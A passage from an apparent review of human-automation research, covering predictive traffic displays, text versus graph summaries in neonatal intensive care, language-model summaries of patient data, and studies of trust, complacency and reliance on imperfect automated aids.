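The threat vector was a short line that started from a point on the pilot's own predicted path and pointed towards the place where the intruder would pass closest. Its length equalled the radius of the protected zone, 3 miles. If its tip touched the intruder's predicted path, the two aircraft would come too close unless the pilot acted. As the closest approach drew nearer, the line slid back towards the pilot's aircraft, so its position showed how many seconds were left.

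Suppose both aircraft are level at 325 knots, and the intruder is 5 miles to the right and 3 miles ahead, crossing from right to left. It is 5.8 miles away, well outside the protected zone. In 44 seconds, each aircraft will fly 4 miles, and they will then be 1.4 miles apart. With the baseline display, the pilot has to work this out by watching the intruder's symbol move. The intruder predictor lets the pilot compare two lines, and the threat vector shows the comparison on the screen.

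Fifteen flight instructors, with an average of 341 flight hours, flew 60 scenarios of one to two minutes each on a desktop simulator. (The number of instructors is 18 in the abstract, but the statistics fit 15.) They had to reach a waypoint while holding height, speed and heading as closely as they could, and manoeuvre if the intruder was going to come within 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically. They also watched for faint marks in a strip along the top of the screen, as a stand-in for looking out of the window. Pilots could see a mark only by looking straight at it, so slow responses meant they were looking at the traffic display.

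Wickens and Morphew had reason to doubt that more prediction would help. Extra lines on the display add clutter, and pilots may work harder to use them. Earlier research by Yeh and Wickens had found that predictive displays could improve tracking while raising workload.

The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the displays were equally good. The workload figures come from the pilots' own ratings on a standard NASA questionnaire.

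| Measure | Effect of more prediction | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflicts | Fewer with each addition | Below 1% |
| Actual conflicts | Fewer with each addition | 9% |
| Overall workload | Lower with each addition | 8% |
| Mental demand | Lower with each addition | Below 1% |
| Time to notice a mark | About 4.1 seconds on average | No reliable difference |

According to the abstract, both additions reduced predicted and actual conflicts, but the evidence is strong only for predicted ones. That measure also favours the threat vector. A pilot was in a predicted conflict when the tip of the vector would touch the intruder's line. Pilots who had the vector could see this happen, while the others had to avoid a condition that their screen did not show. The drop in predicted conflicts may therefore be partly due to pilots following the instruction to keep one symbol away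 from another. Actual conflicts are a better measure of whether pilots decided well, but the improvement in that measure could still be due to chance.

Most of the reduction in workload came from adding the intruder's predicted path. The threat vector lowered mental demand a little further but hardly changed the other workload ratings. Pilots tended to turn more and flew longer paths with the vector than with the intruder predictor alone. Wickens and Morphew suggest that the extra manoeuvring, or the effort of reading the vector, offset some of the reduction in workload. The prediction seems to have changed how pilots chose to avoid the intruder as well as how easily they could see the problem.

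Saving mental effort did not give pilots more time to look outside. Pilots took about as long to notice the marks with every display and missed roughly 30% of them, although each mark stayed visible for up to 15 seconds. The additions did no harm here either, which makes clutter less of a concern.

The intruder in this experiment never changed its course or speed, so its predicted path was always right. In 54 of the 60 scenarios it was on course for a conflict, so pilots rarely had to decide whether to manoeuvre. Wickens and Morphew inferred understanding from conflicts and workload, without asking pilots what they thought the intruder would do. Within those limits, their results support prediction as an aid, since pilots flew at least as safely and found the task less mentally demanding when the computer extrapolated the intruder's path.

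### Graphs and expert text in neonatal care

On a neonatal intensive care unit, researchers tried replacing graphs with text. Staff there usually follow a baby's heart rate, oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and blood pressure as lines on a screen. Such trend displays have not always improved care when hospitals introduced them. One possible reason is that the lines are hard to read, partly because loose probes produce false readings.

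In 2005, Law, Freer and colleagues compared graphs with written descriptions in a study of 40 doctors and nurses. Each participant saw recordings from real babies, each about 40 minutes long, half as graphs and half as text, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18 that included doing nothing. Two experts wrote the text, describing how the readings changed and what staff had done but leaving out any medical interpretation.

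Staff chose more of the suitable actions when they read text than when they read graphs, and they took about as long with either format. Doctors and nurses at different levels of experience did not differ significantly. Yet most participants said they preferred the graphs.

Staff may have preferred the graphs partly because they used similar ones every day. A graph also lets a nurse judge for herself whether a dip is real. On the ward, she has little chance to discover that text would have helped her more, because she sees each baby's data in only one format.

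Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* and added text from BT-45, the rule-based prototype from the BabyTalk project. Thirty-five staff at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh each judged 24 new scenarios, eight in each format, with up to three minutes per scenario. On the graphs, staff could click a line for an exact value or a marker for details of an event. For the expert text, a specialist in newborn care and two experienced nurses each drafted a summary and then agreed on one version.

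The same three experts sorted the 18 actions for each scenario into suitable, harmless but unnecessary, and inappropriate, meaning potentially harmful. The score for a scenario was

(suitable actions chosen / all suitable actions) − (inappropriate actions chosen / all inappropriate actions)

If two actions are suitable and 13 are inappropriate, someone who picks one suitable action and two inappropriate ones scores 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. The table shows the average scores.

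| Staff | Graphs | Expert text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Staff again did better with expert text than with graphs, and also better than with the computer's text. The average time they took to choose their first suitable action did not differ reliably, at 73 seconds with graphs, 77 with expert text and 79 with computer text. Junior nurses appeared to gain most from expert text, but there were only eight of them, and the differences between staff groups were small enough to be due to chance.

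The advantage of 0.06 is modest. If every scenario had two suitable actions, it would mean one more suitable action in each set of eight scenarios. When van der Meulen and colleagues compared all three formats at once, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second analysis, treating the scenarios rather than the staff as the sample, gave a much clearer result.

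### How far the scores measure good decisions

The scoring formula is lenient towards people who choose many actions. In the example with two suitable and 13 inappropriate actions, someone who picks both suitable actions and three inappropriate ones scores 0.77, while someone who picks just one suitable action scores 0.50, although a doctor might think the second response safer. Law and colleagues originally counted only suitable actions, so a participant who ticked every box would have received full marks. Van der Meulen's team rescored the earlier data with the new formula and still found that text did better.

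They also used a stricter measure, the share of each person's chosen actions that were suitable, and found no significant difference between the three formats. Expert text helped staff find more of the actions the baby needed, but there is no clear evidence that it made any single choice more likely to be right. Staff may simply have chosen more actions after reading it.

A further problem is that the experts who wrote the text also decided which actions counted as suitable. If they thought a slow fall in blood pressure was the main event, they would probably describe it clearly and mark blood pressure support as a suitable action. Participants who read their text then got indirect information about the correct answers that readers of the graphs and the computer text did not. The experts removed clinical interpretation from their text, and a computer scientist checked that they had, but the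 experts still had to judge which changes mattered enough to describe. Separate experts could have chosen the suitable actions without seeing the text.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of format from the effect of content. The experts ignored readings from loose probes and described only obvious changes, whereas the graphs showed every reading. The text may have helped mainly because a person had already cleaned the data. A graph without the false readings might have helped as much, or more, because it would also have kept the shape of each trend. The graphs marked only events that the expert text mentioned, so the text's advantage probably came from how the experts handled the continuous readings.

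Expert text was also impractical for a working ward, where three clinicians do not have time to agree on a summary of the last 45 minutes, so the result for computer-generated text is more relevant in practice. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that this text was at least as good as the graphs, which goes somewhat beyond their data. They found no significant difference, but judging from the published statistics, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 0.05 in either direction, nearly as large as the advantage of expert text. However, staff had long practice with graphs and almost none with this kind of text, so they might have done better with it after a few weeks.

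### What the computer's text lacked

Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the text, and none of them seemed to notice. Several said, however, that descriptions in the sessions with computer-written text were sometimes "awkward" or "inconsistent". Researchers compared the two kinds of text and found that the experts' descriptions were longer, had a more coherent grammatical structure, read more like a story, and more often grouped related measurements together.

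An invented example shows why grouping could matter. A program might write, "Oxygen saturation fell to 80%. Carbon dioxide rose to 9. The ventilator was adjusted. Oxygen saturation was 94%." An expert might write, "From 10:40 oxygen saturation fell to 80% as carbon dioxide rose. Both recovered within five minutes of a change to the ventilator." The expert's version makes clear, without giving a diagnosis, that the two changes began and ended together, and that they ended after the staff acted. Someone reading the program's version has to work out that sequence, much as they would from graphs.

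Better grammar alone would not close this gap. The prototype, which Portet, Reiter and colleagues (2009) describe in *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, can express a link between the ventilator change and the recovery only if it detects that link before it generates the text. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from missing links, because the expert text was also longer and may have contained more useful facts.

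### BT-Nurse on the ward

The BabyTalk team next tested BT-Nurse, its program for shift summaries, at the bedside. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues report a two-month trial in the same Edinburgh unit. The software produced a summary from the live records in under a minute. The outgoing nurse, the incoming nurse or both then read it beside the cot. The summary covered the baby's current status and problems, but only two of the ten body systems that a full summary would include, breathing and circulation.

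Fifty-four nurses gave 165 evaluations of 148 summaries about 31 babies. They said whether they agreed that a summary was understandable, accurate and helpful.

| | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Accurate | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Helpful | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The nurses rated the summaries highest for readability, lower for accuracy and lowest for usefulness. Nurses who had just looked after the baby for a shift disputed the accuracy in 7 of 73 evaluations, while incoming nurses did so in 2 of 92. This difference may be due to chance, but it could also be that incoming nurses have less to check a summary against, because they have only heard a handover. If so, their approval is weaker evidence of accuracy, though they are the people who most need a summary.

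Hunter and colleagues divided the comments into 237 separate remarks, of which 109 asked for missing content and 46 pointed out incorrect content. Many of the requests were about body systems the program did not cover, but even excluding those, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One nurse wrote that a baby was very small and that the summary should have mentioned the size 2.0 breathing tube. The program never reported tube size because it is usually unimportant. Most of the incorrect content came from software bugs, such as one that listed problems staff had already resolved.

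Eight remarks were about the story as a whole, such as missing links between an observation and the treatment that followed, or the lack of an overall picture. The expert text in the earlier experiment had done better on this point. There was also some evidence that a summary could improve understanding, since one nurse wrote that the program had detected a change in heart rate that she had missed. The trial could not show how often that happened, because nobody tested what nurses knew about the baby before and after reading a summary.

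The trial measured opinions rather than decisions. Outgoing nurses judged whether a summary would help them write their own, and incoming nurses judged whether it would help them plan care, but the researchers did not compare the care that followed. Staff in Law's experiment had preferred the less effective format, so the majority in favour of BT-Nurse does not show that it helped anyone make better decisions. Conversely, the 41% of evaluations that did not call a summary helpful may include summaries that would have improved a decision.

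The trial does show that software could write mostly readable summaries from a working unit's records, without nurses having to enter anything extra. A later paper from the project, *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (2012), notes that the records were hard to process because they were meant mainly to be displayed to staff. It concludes that a system fit for regular use would need much more engineering.

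### Language-model summaries beside charts

Designers can also place a language model's summaries next to the charts. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried this with 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling, whose patients increasingly bring months of readings from watches and home blood pressure monitors.

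The researchers created six fictional patients at moderate to very high risk of heart disease, each with a year of data on physical activity, sitting time, sleep and blood pressure. Every participant reviewed three patients with charts alone and three with the same charts plus summaries by a language model. The summaries listed trends and unusual readings and compared the patient's activity with World Health Organization recommendations. If the participant selected a different period, such as a week or six months, the model wrote new summaries. Participants adjusted a draft exercise plan for each patient, which took about five to seven minutes.

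| Average rating | Charts only | Charts and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| Confidence in the plan, out of 5 | 4.27 | 4.38 |

Average workload, usability and confidence were all slightly better with the summaries, but the differences in workload and usability were not statistically significant, and confidence was about the same. (The paper reports a fall in workload of about 3.9 points, but its averages differ by 2.9.) With 16 participants, only a large effect would have been clear. There was also little room for improvement, since participants already found the charts easy to use and the work light.

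The participants were unusually well prepared to read charts. They averaged 9.5 out of 12 on a chart-reading test, and 12 of the 16 regularly worked with such data. One said that the summaries made little difference to someone who could interpret the charts, but would be very useful to a general practitioner. The study included no general practitioners, but the claim is plausible and would fit the scores of the junior nurses in Edinburgh, who appeared to gain most from expert text.

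In interviews, 15 of the 16 participants said the summaries reduced information overload or helped them make sense of the data. The questionnaire results look weaker, but the questionnaires compared the whole task under two conditions, while the interviews asked about a feature participants had just seen. A summary can save effort in one step without noticeably reducing the effort of the whole task, especially if the reader spends the saved effort checking the summary.

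The interviews revealed more about how people worked. Many participants read the summary first and then went to particular charts to confirm it, instead of starting by looking through every chart. One said this spared them having to "make a summary in my head". Another expected to spend less time on the data and more with the patient. Several wanted the summary to connect the measurements as well as describe each one, for example by showing whether blood pressure had been worse in weeks with less exercise. In Edinburgh, too, the computer's text had been worse than the experts' at connecting related measurements.

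This habit could make omissions from a summary harder to notice, even when all the data is on the screen. If a summary leaves out a gradual rise in blood pressure, the reader has less reason to look at the chart that shows it. Pakianathan and colleagues did not remove important facts from some summaries to test this.

The summaries in the study seem to have been fairly accurate. When the researchers later generated 35 more with the same model and data, the averages stated in the text were off by about 4% on average, and half were off by less than 0.5%. But there were also errors of interpretation. One participant noticed that a summary had put a patient in a stage of high blood pressure although the readings were below the cut-off. Checking the averages would not have revealed this error.

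Participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans, with a correlation of 0.46. The paper reports a 0.1% probability of getting this result by chance, which fits 48 independent pairs of ratings. But the 48 pairs came from 16 people who each gave ratings for three patients, and someone who gives high ratings for one patient will often do so for the next. With 16 independent pairs, the probability would be about 7%. Even a firm correlation would not show that the confidence was justified, because the researchers did not score the plans. They describe the study as exploratory and make no claim about clinical performance.

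The participants then spent about 15 minutes with a chat tool that answered questions about one patient's data and drew charts on request. Several said it let them do analyses they lacked the skills to do themselves. They also valued its speed, because some have only 20 minutes for a consultation. One participant said they would consider using it instead of reviewing the raw data.

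## When operators trust the output and when they check it

The cardiac specialist who might use a chat tool in place of the raw data has to decide whether to check its output, as does anyone who uses a forecast, score, alarm or summary. Checking takes time and usually confirms the output, but skipping the check lets the occasional error through. Operators check too much in some cases and too little in others.

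In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, and its navigation system began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading alone. The crew accepted the estimates for about a day while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines, Lee and See contrast this accident with the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

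### How trust forms

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust matters most when a system is too complicated to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. Controllers don't have time to rework every conflict forecast, so they rely partly on trust in place of full understanding.

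In their account, three kinds of information support trust:

- Performance is what the automation does, including how often it has been right.
- Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Suppose two air traffic controllers use a conflict forecast that has been right for months but then fails several times during a storm. One controller knows only its record. She can't tell whether the software has broken or was never as good as it seemed, and she may distrust it for weeks. The other also knows that it projects aircraft along straight lines (process) and that its designers meant it for cruising traffic (purpose), so he expects it to fail while aircraft are turning to avoid storm clouds and trusts it again once they fly straight.

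This fits Lee and See's conclusion that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be more fragile than trust based on several. People also infer one kind of information from another, for example by guessing how a system works from its results. If what they see later conflicts with that guess, they trust the system less.

Operators start to form trust in a system before they use it, because they hear about it from colleagues. A nurse whose colleagues call the sepsis alert useless starts with low trust, even if the hospital has since installed a better model. Trust also varies with occupation. In a 1996 study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

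Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator has poor resolution if they rate their trust at 6, 6.5 and 7 out of 10 for aids that are right 60%, 80% and 99% of the time. The second controller's trust in the storm showed high specificity. An operator without it can have the right level of trust on average and still trust the forecast too much in the storm and too little afterwards.

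### Why a trust rating does not settle behaviour

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other influences can therefore still change what the operator does. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since a nurse who trusts a risk score may trust her own judgement more.

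People who score high on a complacency questionnaire can detect more automation failures than people who score low. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures under one condition and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but they present this as an idea for further research.

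Recent research on AI advice has moved from trust ratings towards records of what people do with the advice in each case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that recorded whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. They argue that neither a trust score nor the share of advice people accept can show this.

Suppose a score correctly sorts 90 of 100 patients into those who need urgent care and those who don't. One nurse always follows the score, so she is right 90 times. Another checks each output and overrules 10 of the 90 correct ones and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so she is right 86 times. She does worse even though she has some ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If the score's accuracy drops to 70% and she overrules correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, she is right about 80 times,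 while the nurse who always follows the score is right 70 times.

In this example, checking is worthwhile once the score's accuracy falls below about 84%. Raees and Papangelis would not call the first nurse's reliance appropriate, because she just goes along with the system. That judgement is reasonable if the score may become less accurate without warning, but her patients do better on a ward where its accuracy stays at 90%. The research so far provides little evidence about trained operators, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

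### The 70% crossover

Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* how reliable an aid must be to help. They collected 35 data points from 20 studies of aids that diagnosed the state of a system. Each point related the aid's reliability to how much better or worse people performed with it than without it. According to a straight line fitted to the points, aids improved performance when their reliability was above about 70% and worsened it when their reliability was lower.

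Operators could ignore a bad aid, so the harm it does needs explaining. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more when workload was high. They inferred that busy people relied on a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks, even though it made their decisions worse. In the student experiment on spoken alerts described earlier, alerts that were right in 60% of trials did more harm than good, which is consistent with the crossover. But Dixon and Wickens ran that experiment too, so it may not be independent evidence.

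The regression describes an average over many tasks, so it doesn't give the minimum accuracy a particular aid needs to be useful. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone could gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time, while an expert who is right 95% of the time might gain nothing from one that is right 90% of the time. Several of the 35 data points came from the same studies, so they carry less information than 35 separate experiments would. Studies with poor aids may also have differed from studies with good ones in other ways, such as task difficulty.

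Reliability is also harder to interpret when events are rare, because it counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. For example, if 3.3% of patients have sepsis, an alarm system might catch 60% of cases, with one in five of its alarms correct. For every 1,000 patients, it would miss 13 cases and raise about 79 false alarms, so it would be right for about 91% of patients. That is far above the crossover, but a nurse would find no sepsis at four out of five alarms.

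For alarms, it therefore makes more sense to relate behaviour to the share of alarms that are true and the share of silences that are right (the negative predictive value). A later meta-analysis in Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), took this approach. People more often acted on alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true (slope 0.74), and more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more dependable (slope 0.89). Checking fell as the automation improved, with slopes of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silence, though the difference between these two slopes could be due to chance.

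If these slopes relate one percentage to another, operators respond without checking to about 7 more of every 100 alarms when the share of true alarms is 10 points higher. People adjust in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. A close match between the percentage of alarms that are true and the percentage that get unchecked responses can even be a bad sign. Suppose 80% of alarms are true, checking is impossible, and an operator obeys a random 80% of all alarms. She is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases, but would be right in 80% if she obeyed every alarm.

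Schuler also ran an experiment in which 125 people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They learned from feedback after each trial and moved towards a strategy he had calculated to be optimal. In further work on similar tasks, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to attend more to the tracking. They would have seemed careless to anyone who saw only their detection results.

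### Complacency when attention is divided

The classic experiments on complacency also gave people several tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation kept a target centred by hand, managed fuel, and monitored an automated system that detected and corrected engine faults. The automation sometimes missed a fault, and participants had to notice it on the gauges.

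For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. The group with constant reliability detected about 33% of the faults the automation missed, while the other group detected about 82%. When monitoring was the only task, people detected these faults very well whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently read the gauges and recognise a fault, so the poor results came from how they divided their attention.

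How much checking an aid deserves depends on what else the operator could do with the time. Let *r* be the chance that an output is right, *d* the chance that a check would expose an error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *k* the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Consider an output that is right 99% of the time, where a check exposes 80% of errors and an undetected error causes a loss of 500 units. Each check then prevents an average loss of 4 units. An operator who has little else to do, and loses 2 units by checking, should check. During a busy period, when a check takes attention from work worth 6 units, the same operator should not. Checking less under a heavy workload can therefore be a sensible choice.

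By this standard, a low detection rate alone doesn't prove complacency. The comparison with the variable group makes complacency a more convincing explanation, since those people had the same tasks and caught far more. They also saw periods of poor performance that reminded them to check the automation, while the group with steady automation had few such reminders.

An automated aid can make even experienced operators worse at catching its failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of free flight, in which pilots choose their own routes. The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When it worked reliably, they performed better and reported less mental work. But they were better at detecting one particular conflict with no aid than with an imperfect one.

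This seems to contradict the radar records described earlier, in which controllers often turned an aircraft before the conflict alert sounded. The difference may be that those controllers were directing the traffic themselves, while controllers under free flight mostly monitor it and can come to rely on a conflict aid as their main way of finding conflicts. If that is the reason, evidence that operators cope well with an imperfect alert may not apply when automation takes over more of the work that kept them informed.

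A missing prediction and a wrong one also call for different defences. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two by looking at the first failure after a long run of correct advice. They treated failing to cope with missing advice as complacency, and following incorrect advice as automation bias. The operator has to look at the data unprompted to catch missing advice, whereas incorrect advice provides a prompt that points to the wrong answer.

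In the late 1990s, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied pilots in a simulated air-to-ground targeting task in which an automated cue marked the supposed location of a target. The cue drew the pilots' attention even when it was wrong, although they knew it was fallible. A bright marker attracts the eye before pilots have decided how much to trust it, so warning them that the cue may be wrong can change what they believe without stopping the marker from drawing their attention. Looking at the marker also leaves them less time to search the rest of the scene. Lowering trust may therefore do little to prevent this kind of error.

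### Good aids that people underuse

When the raw data are easy to see and the person has nothing else to do, the opposite failure is common. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared how well people performed with an aid to how well they could have performed with it. Participants recruited at Flinders University in Australia judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the task was hard.

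The researchers presented the pictures as mineral samples and told participants that an aid, which tested the samples' chemistry, was right 93% of the time. In the first experiment the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants saw its verdict before each picture and learned after each answer whether they were right. They judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with the aid.

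The aid helped, but less than it should have. In the table, the observed figures come from participants' average rates in the first experiment. The other figures are calculated for a person with the same unaided accuracy, assuming both colours were equally common.

| How the person decides | Errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Without the aid (observed) | 16 |
| With the aid, settling disagreements by a coin toss | 11 |
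| With the aid (observed) | 10 |
| Copying the aid every time | 7 |
| Making the best use of the aid's verdict | 5 |
| Making the best use of the verdict and its strength | 4 |

Participants would have made fewer errors if they had ignored the pictures and copied the aid's verdicts. They could have made even fewer by combining the two sources. A verdict that is right 93% of the time has odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour, so a person should overrule it only if the evidence in the picture favours the other colour by more than 13 to 1. Participants leaned towards the aid's verdict, but gave it much less weight than those odds justified.

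The last row of the table comes from a formula for combining independent judgements. If *d*′ measures how well each party tells the colours apart, the best possible combined value is

√(*d*′ of the person² + *d*′ of the aid²).

Here the person has a *d*′ of about 2 and the aid has a *d*′ of 3, so the ideal combined *d*′ is 3.6. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment, participants fell short of this ideal by about 1.06 on average, but they gained 0.48 over working alone.

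A second experiment left out the strength figures, and a new group gained about as much from the aid, suggesting that people in the first experiment had made little use of them. A third experiment restored the figures for another new group, who earned or lost points for each answer, and the results were much the same. Participants in the first two experiments did reliably worse than they would have by copying the aid. The shortfall in the third experiment was similar in size to that in the second, but it narrowly missed the researchers' standard of evidence.

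In all three experiments, overall performance came closest to the probability-matching model, in which a person follows a 93%-reliable aid 93% of the time and otherwise uses their own judgement. The match may be a coincidence, because the model failed to predict how strongly people leaned towards the aid's verdict. Bartlett and McCarley tested seven models and none fitted both results, so the evidence that people used the aid inefficiently is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

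People can combine uncertain judgements better than this. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on a similar task with an equally accurate aid, reports that people worked much more efficiently with another person than with the aid. It interprets the difference as strong disuse of automation.

The ideal in these studies assumes that the person and the aid make unrelated errors. That suited the cover story, in which the person looked at colours and the aid used chemistry. In a hospital, a nurse and a risk score may both depend on the same faulty breathing rate, in which case combining them would help less. The participants also had little at stake. But they did worse than if they had simply copied the aid, even when they knew its accuracy and saw its results after every trial, and that comparison doesn't assume unrelated errors.

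The effort of checking may account for much of the difference between these people and those who missed engine faults. In the dot task, the picture was on the screen and judging it was the whole job, so participants could use their own eyes with almost no extra effort. In the simulated flying job, every look at the gauges took attention from tracking or fuel. This explanation is inferred from separate studies, because no single experiment in this group varied both the effort of checking and the quality of the aid across the whole range. If it is right, the same nurse could wrongly overrule a good risk score at a quiet bedside and accept a bad one during a rush.

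### Trust in machine-written summaries

A summary gives the reader weaker grounds for trust than an alarm does. After an alarm, the nurse examines the patient and often learns whether it was right. If a summary omits an allergy, the reader may not find out until someone prescribes the drug. A language model's process is also hard to follow, and its purpose is often general. Lee and See's three supports for trust, which are performance, process and purpose, are therefore all weak, so readers may judge a summary by other signs, such as how well it reads.

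*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) examined such signs with 69 readers who knew machine learning, most of them with doctorates. The study used 150 research papers from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was available. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, one that a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote from the full paper, and the model's rewrite of the original. Some readers were told the source of each abstract, and the others had to guess.

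The readers who guessed couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident they could. Across the study, abstracts the model had edited got the highest ratings for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those it had written entirely got the lowest. Readers' beliefs about authorship also affected their ratings, even when those beliefs were wrong, and readers tended to prefer text they thought a person had written.

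#### Fluent wording

The high ratings for edited abstracts suggest that wording can raise trust even when the research has not improved. The model had only the original abstract and the paper's title, so it had no new evidence to add. It may still have made the findings easier to follow. But the readers' task did not include checking each abstract against its paper, so they could have rated a smoothly written abstract that slightly overstated a result as highly as an accurate one.

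Older research also found that phrasing affects whether people accept advice. Lee and See describe studies in which dominant people preferred software that used firm phrases, such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred tentative ones. These preferences did not depend on whether the advice was right. A language model can write any statement in either tone, so a nurse can learn little about the evidence from a confident tone in a shift summary.

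Readers don't always rate fluent text highly. The fully generated abstracts got the lowest ratings, and Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Hadan and others in which peer reviewers found AI-assisted submissions more polished but less substantial. The model in the 2026 experiment was small even when it came out in 2024, so readers might rate a current model's abstracts higher. Higher ratings alone would not show that the abstracts were more accurate.

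#### What the reader knows

Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, knowledge of language models or practice with a particular tool, and these may have different effects. In Akpinar and colleagues' review of earlier work, people with more experience of AI often trusted it more, while people with deeper technical knowledge could be more cautious. The readers in their own study had plenty of technical knowledge and still couldn't identify the model's writing. But recognizing a model's writing is a different skill from finding errors. A cardiologist may spot an impossible dose without knowing who or what wrote the sentence.

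Subject knowledge helps most when a statement conflicts with something the reader already knows or can see, as when a participant in the cardiac study noticed a wrong blood pressure stage. That knowledge would not reveal a fall that the summary left out. An expert may therefore have good reason to trust the statements in a summary but much less reason to trust that it is complete.

Operators' confidence is a poor guide to which of them need to check the output. The people who read abstracts were sure of their guesses, but the guesses were unreliable. Both that study and the cardiac one measured the attitude in Lee and See's sequence but not the behaviour that matters most on a ward. Neither planted errors and recorded who looked at the source.

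#### Telling readers that a machine wrote the text

Disclosing the use of AI often lowers trust. In a study that Akpinar and colleagues review, Zhu and others found that identical texts got much better ratings when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after they disclosed their use of AI. The drop was smaller among people who thought well of AI. Rae found that disclosure didn't change readers' trust in the quality of the content, but they thought its creators less qualified and less hard-working.

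Lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high. Suppose readers accept 95% of the correct statements in a summary and 85% of the wrong ones, and a label reduces these figures to 80% and 70%. They now reject more correct statements as well as more wrong ones, and are no better at telling the two apart. The label may prevent harm if it makes them open the record, but if they ignore the summary instead, they lose a useful aid, as the participants in the dot task partly did.

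Most of this research concerns advertisements, answers and articles, where the reader can choose a human source. An incoming nurse may not have that choice. If software drafts every handover summary on the ward, they all carry the same label, even one that omits an allergy, so the label doesn't help her decide which to check.

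## Whether informing the operator is safer than recommending an action

A handover summary can describe a patient's condition, for example by noting that blood pressure has fallen since 02:00 while the breathing rate has risen. It can also tell the incoming nurse to call a doctor and prepare antibiotics. Some human factors researchers consider description alone safer. They argue that people recover better from automation's mistakes if it only described the situation than if it also told them what to do.

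The proposed reason is that a person who gets only a description still has to work out from the evidence what to do. The nurse has to consider what the fall in blood pressure means, and she may notice a reading that doesn't fit while doing so. A recommendation lets her skip that step. Similarly, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. Operators can also be slower or less accurate after automation fails than if they had never had it, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) gives the related explanation that they have lost track of the situation.

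Recommendations could also be riskier because they add a second step that can go wrong. If a diagnosis is right 95% of the time, and the recommended action suits the diagnosis 95% of the time, both steps are right only about 90% of the time. The recommendation would then fail more often than the diagnosis, even if operators thought just as hard about it.

### Three direct comparisons

In an early comparison, *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft with the help of an automated aid. Some participants saw the aid's judgement of what the aircraft was, some saw a recommendation, and some saw both. The three versions helped about equally when they were right, but wrong aids did less harm to participants who saw only the judgement.

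The best-known comparison involved pilots flying in icy conditions. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small wing at the back, and cause either to stall. If the wings stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but if the tailplane stalls, the pilot pulls the nose up. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

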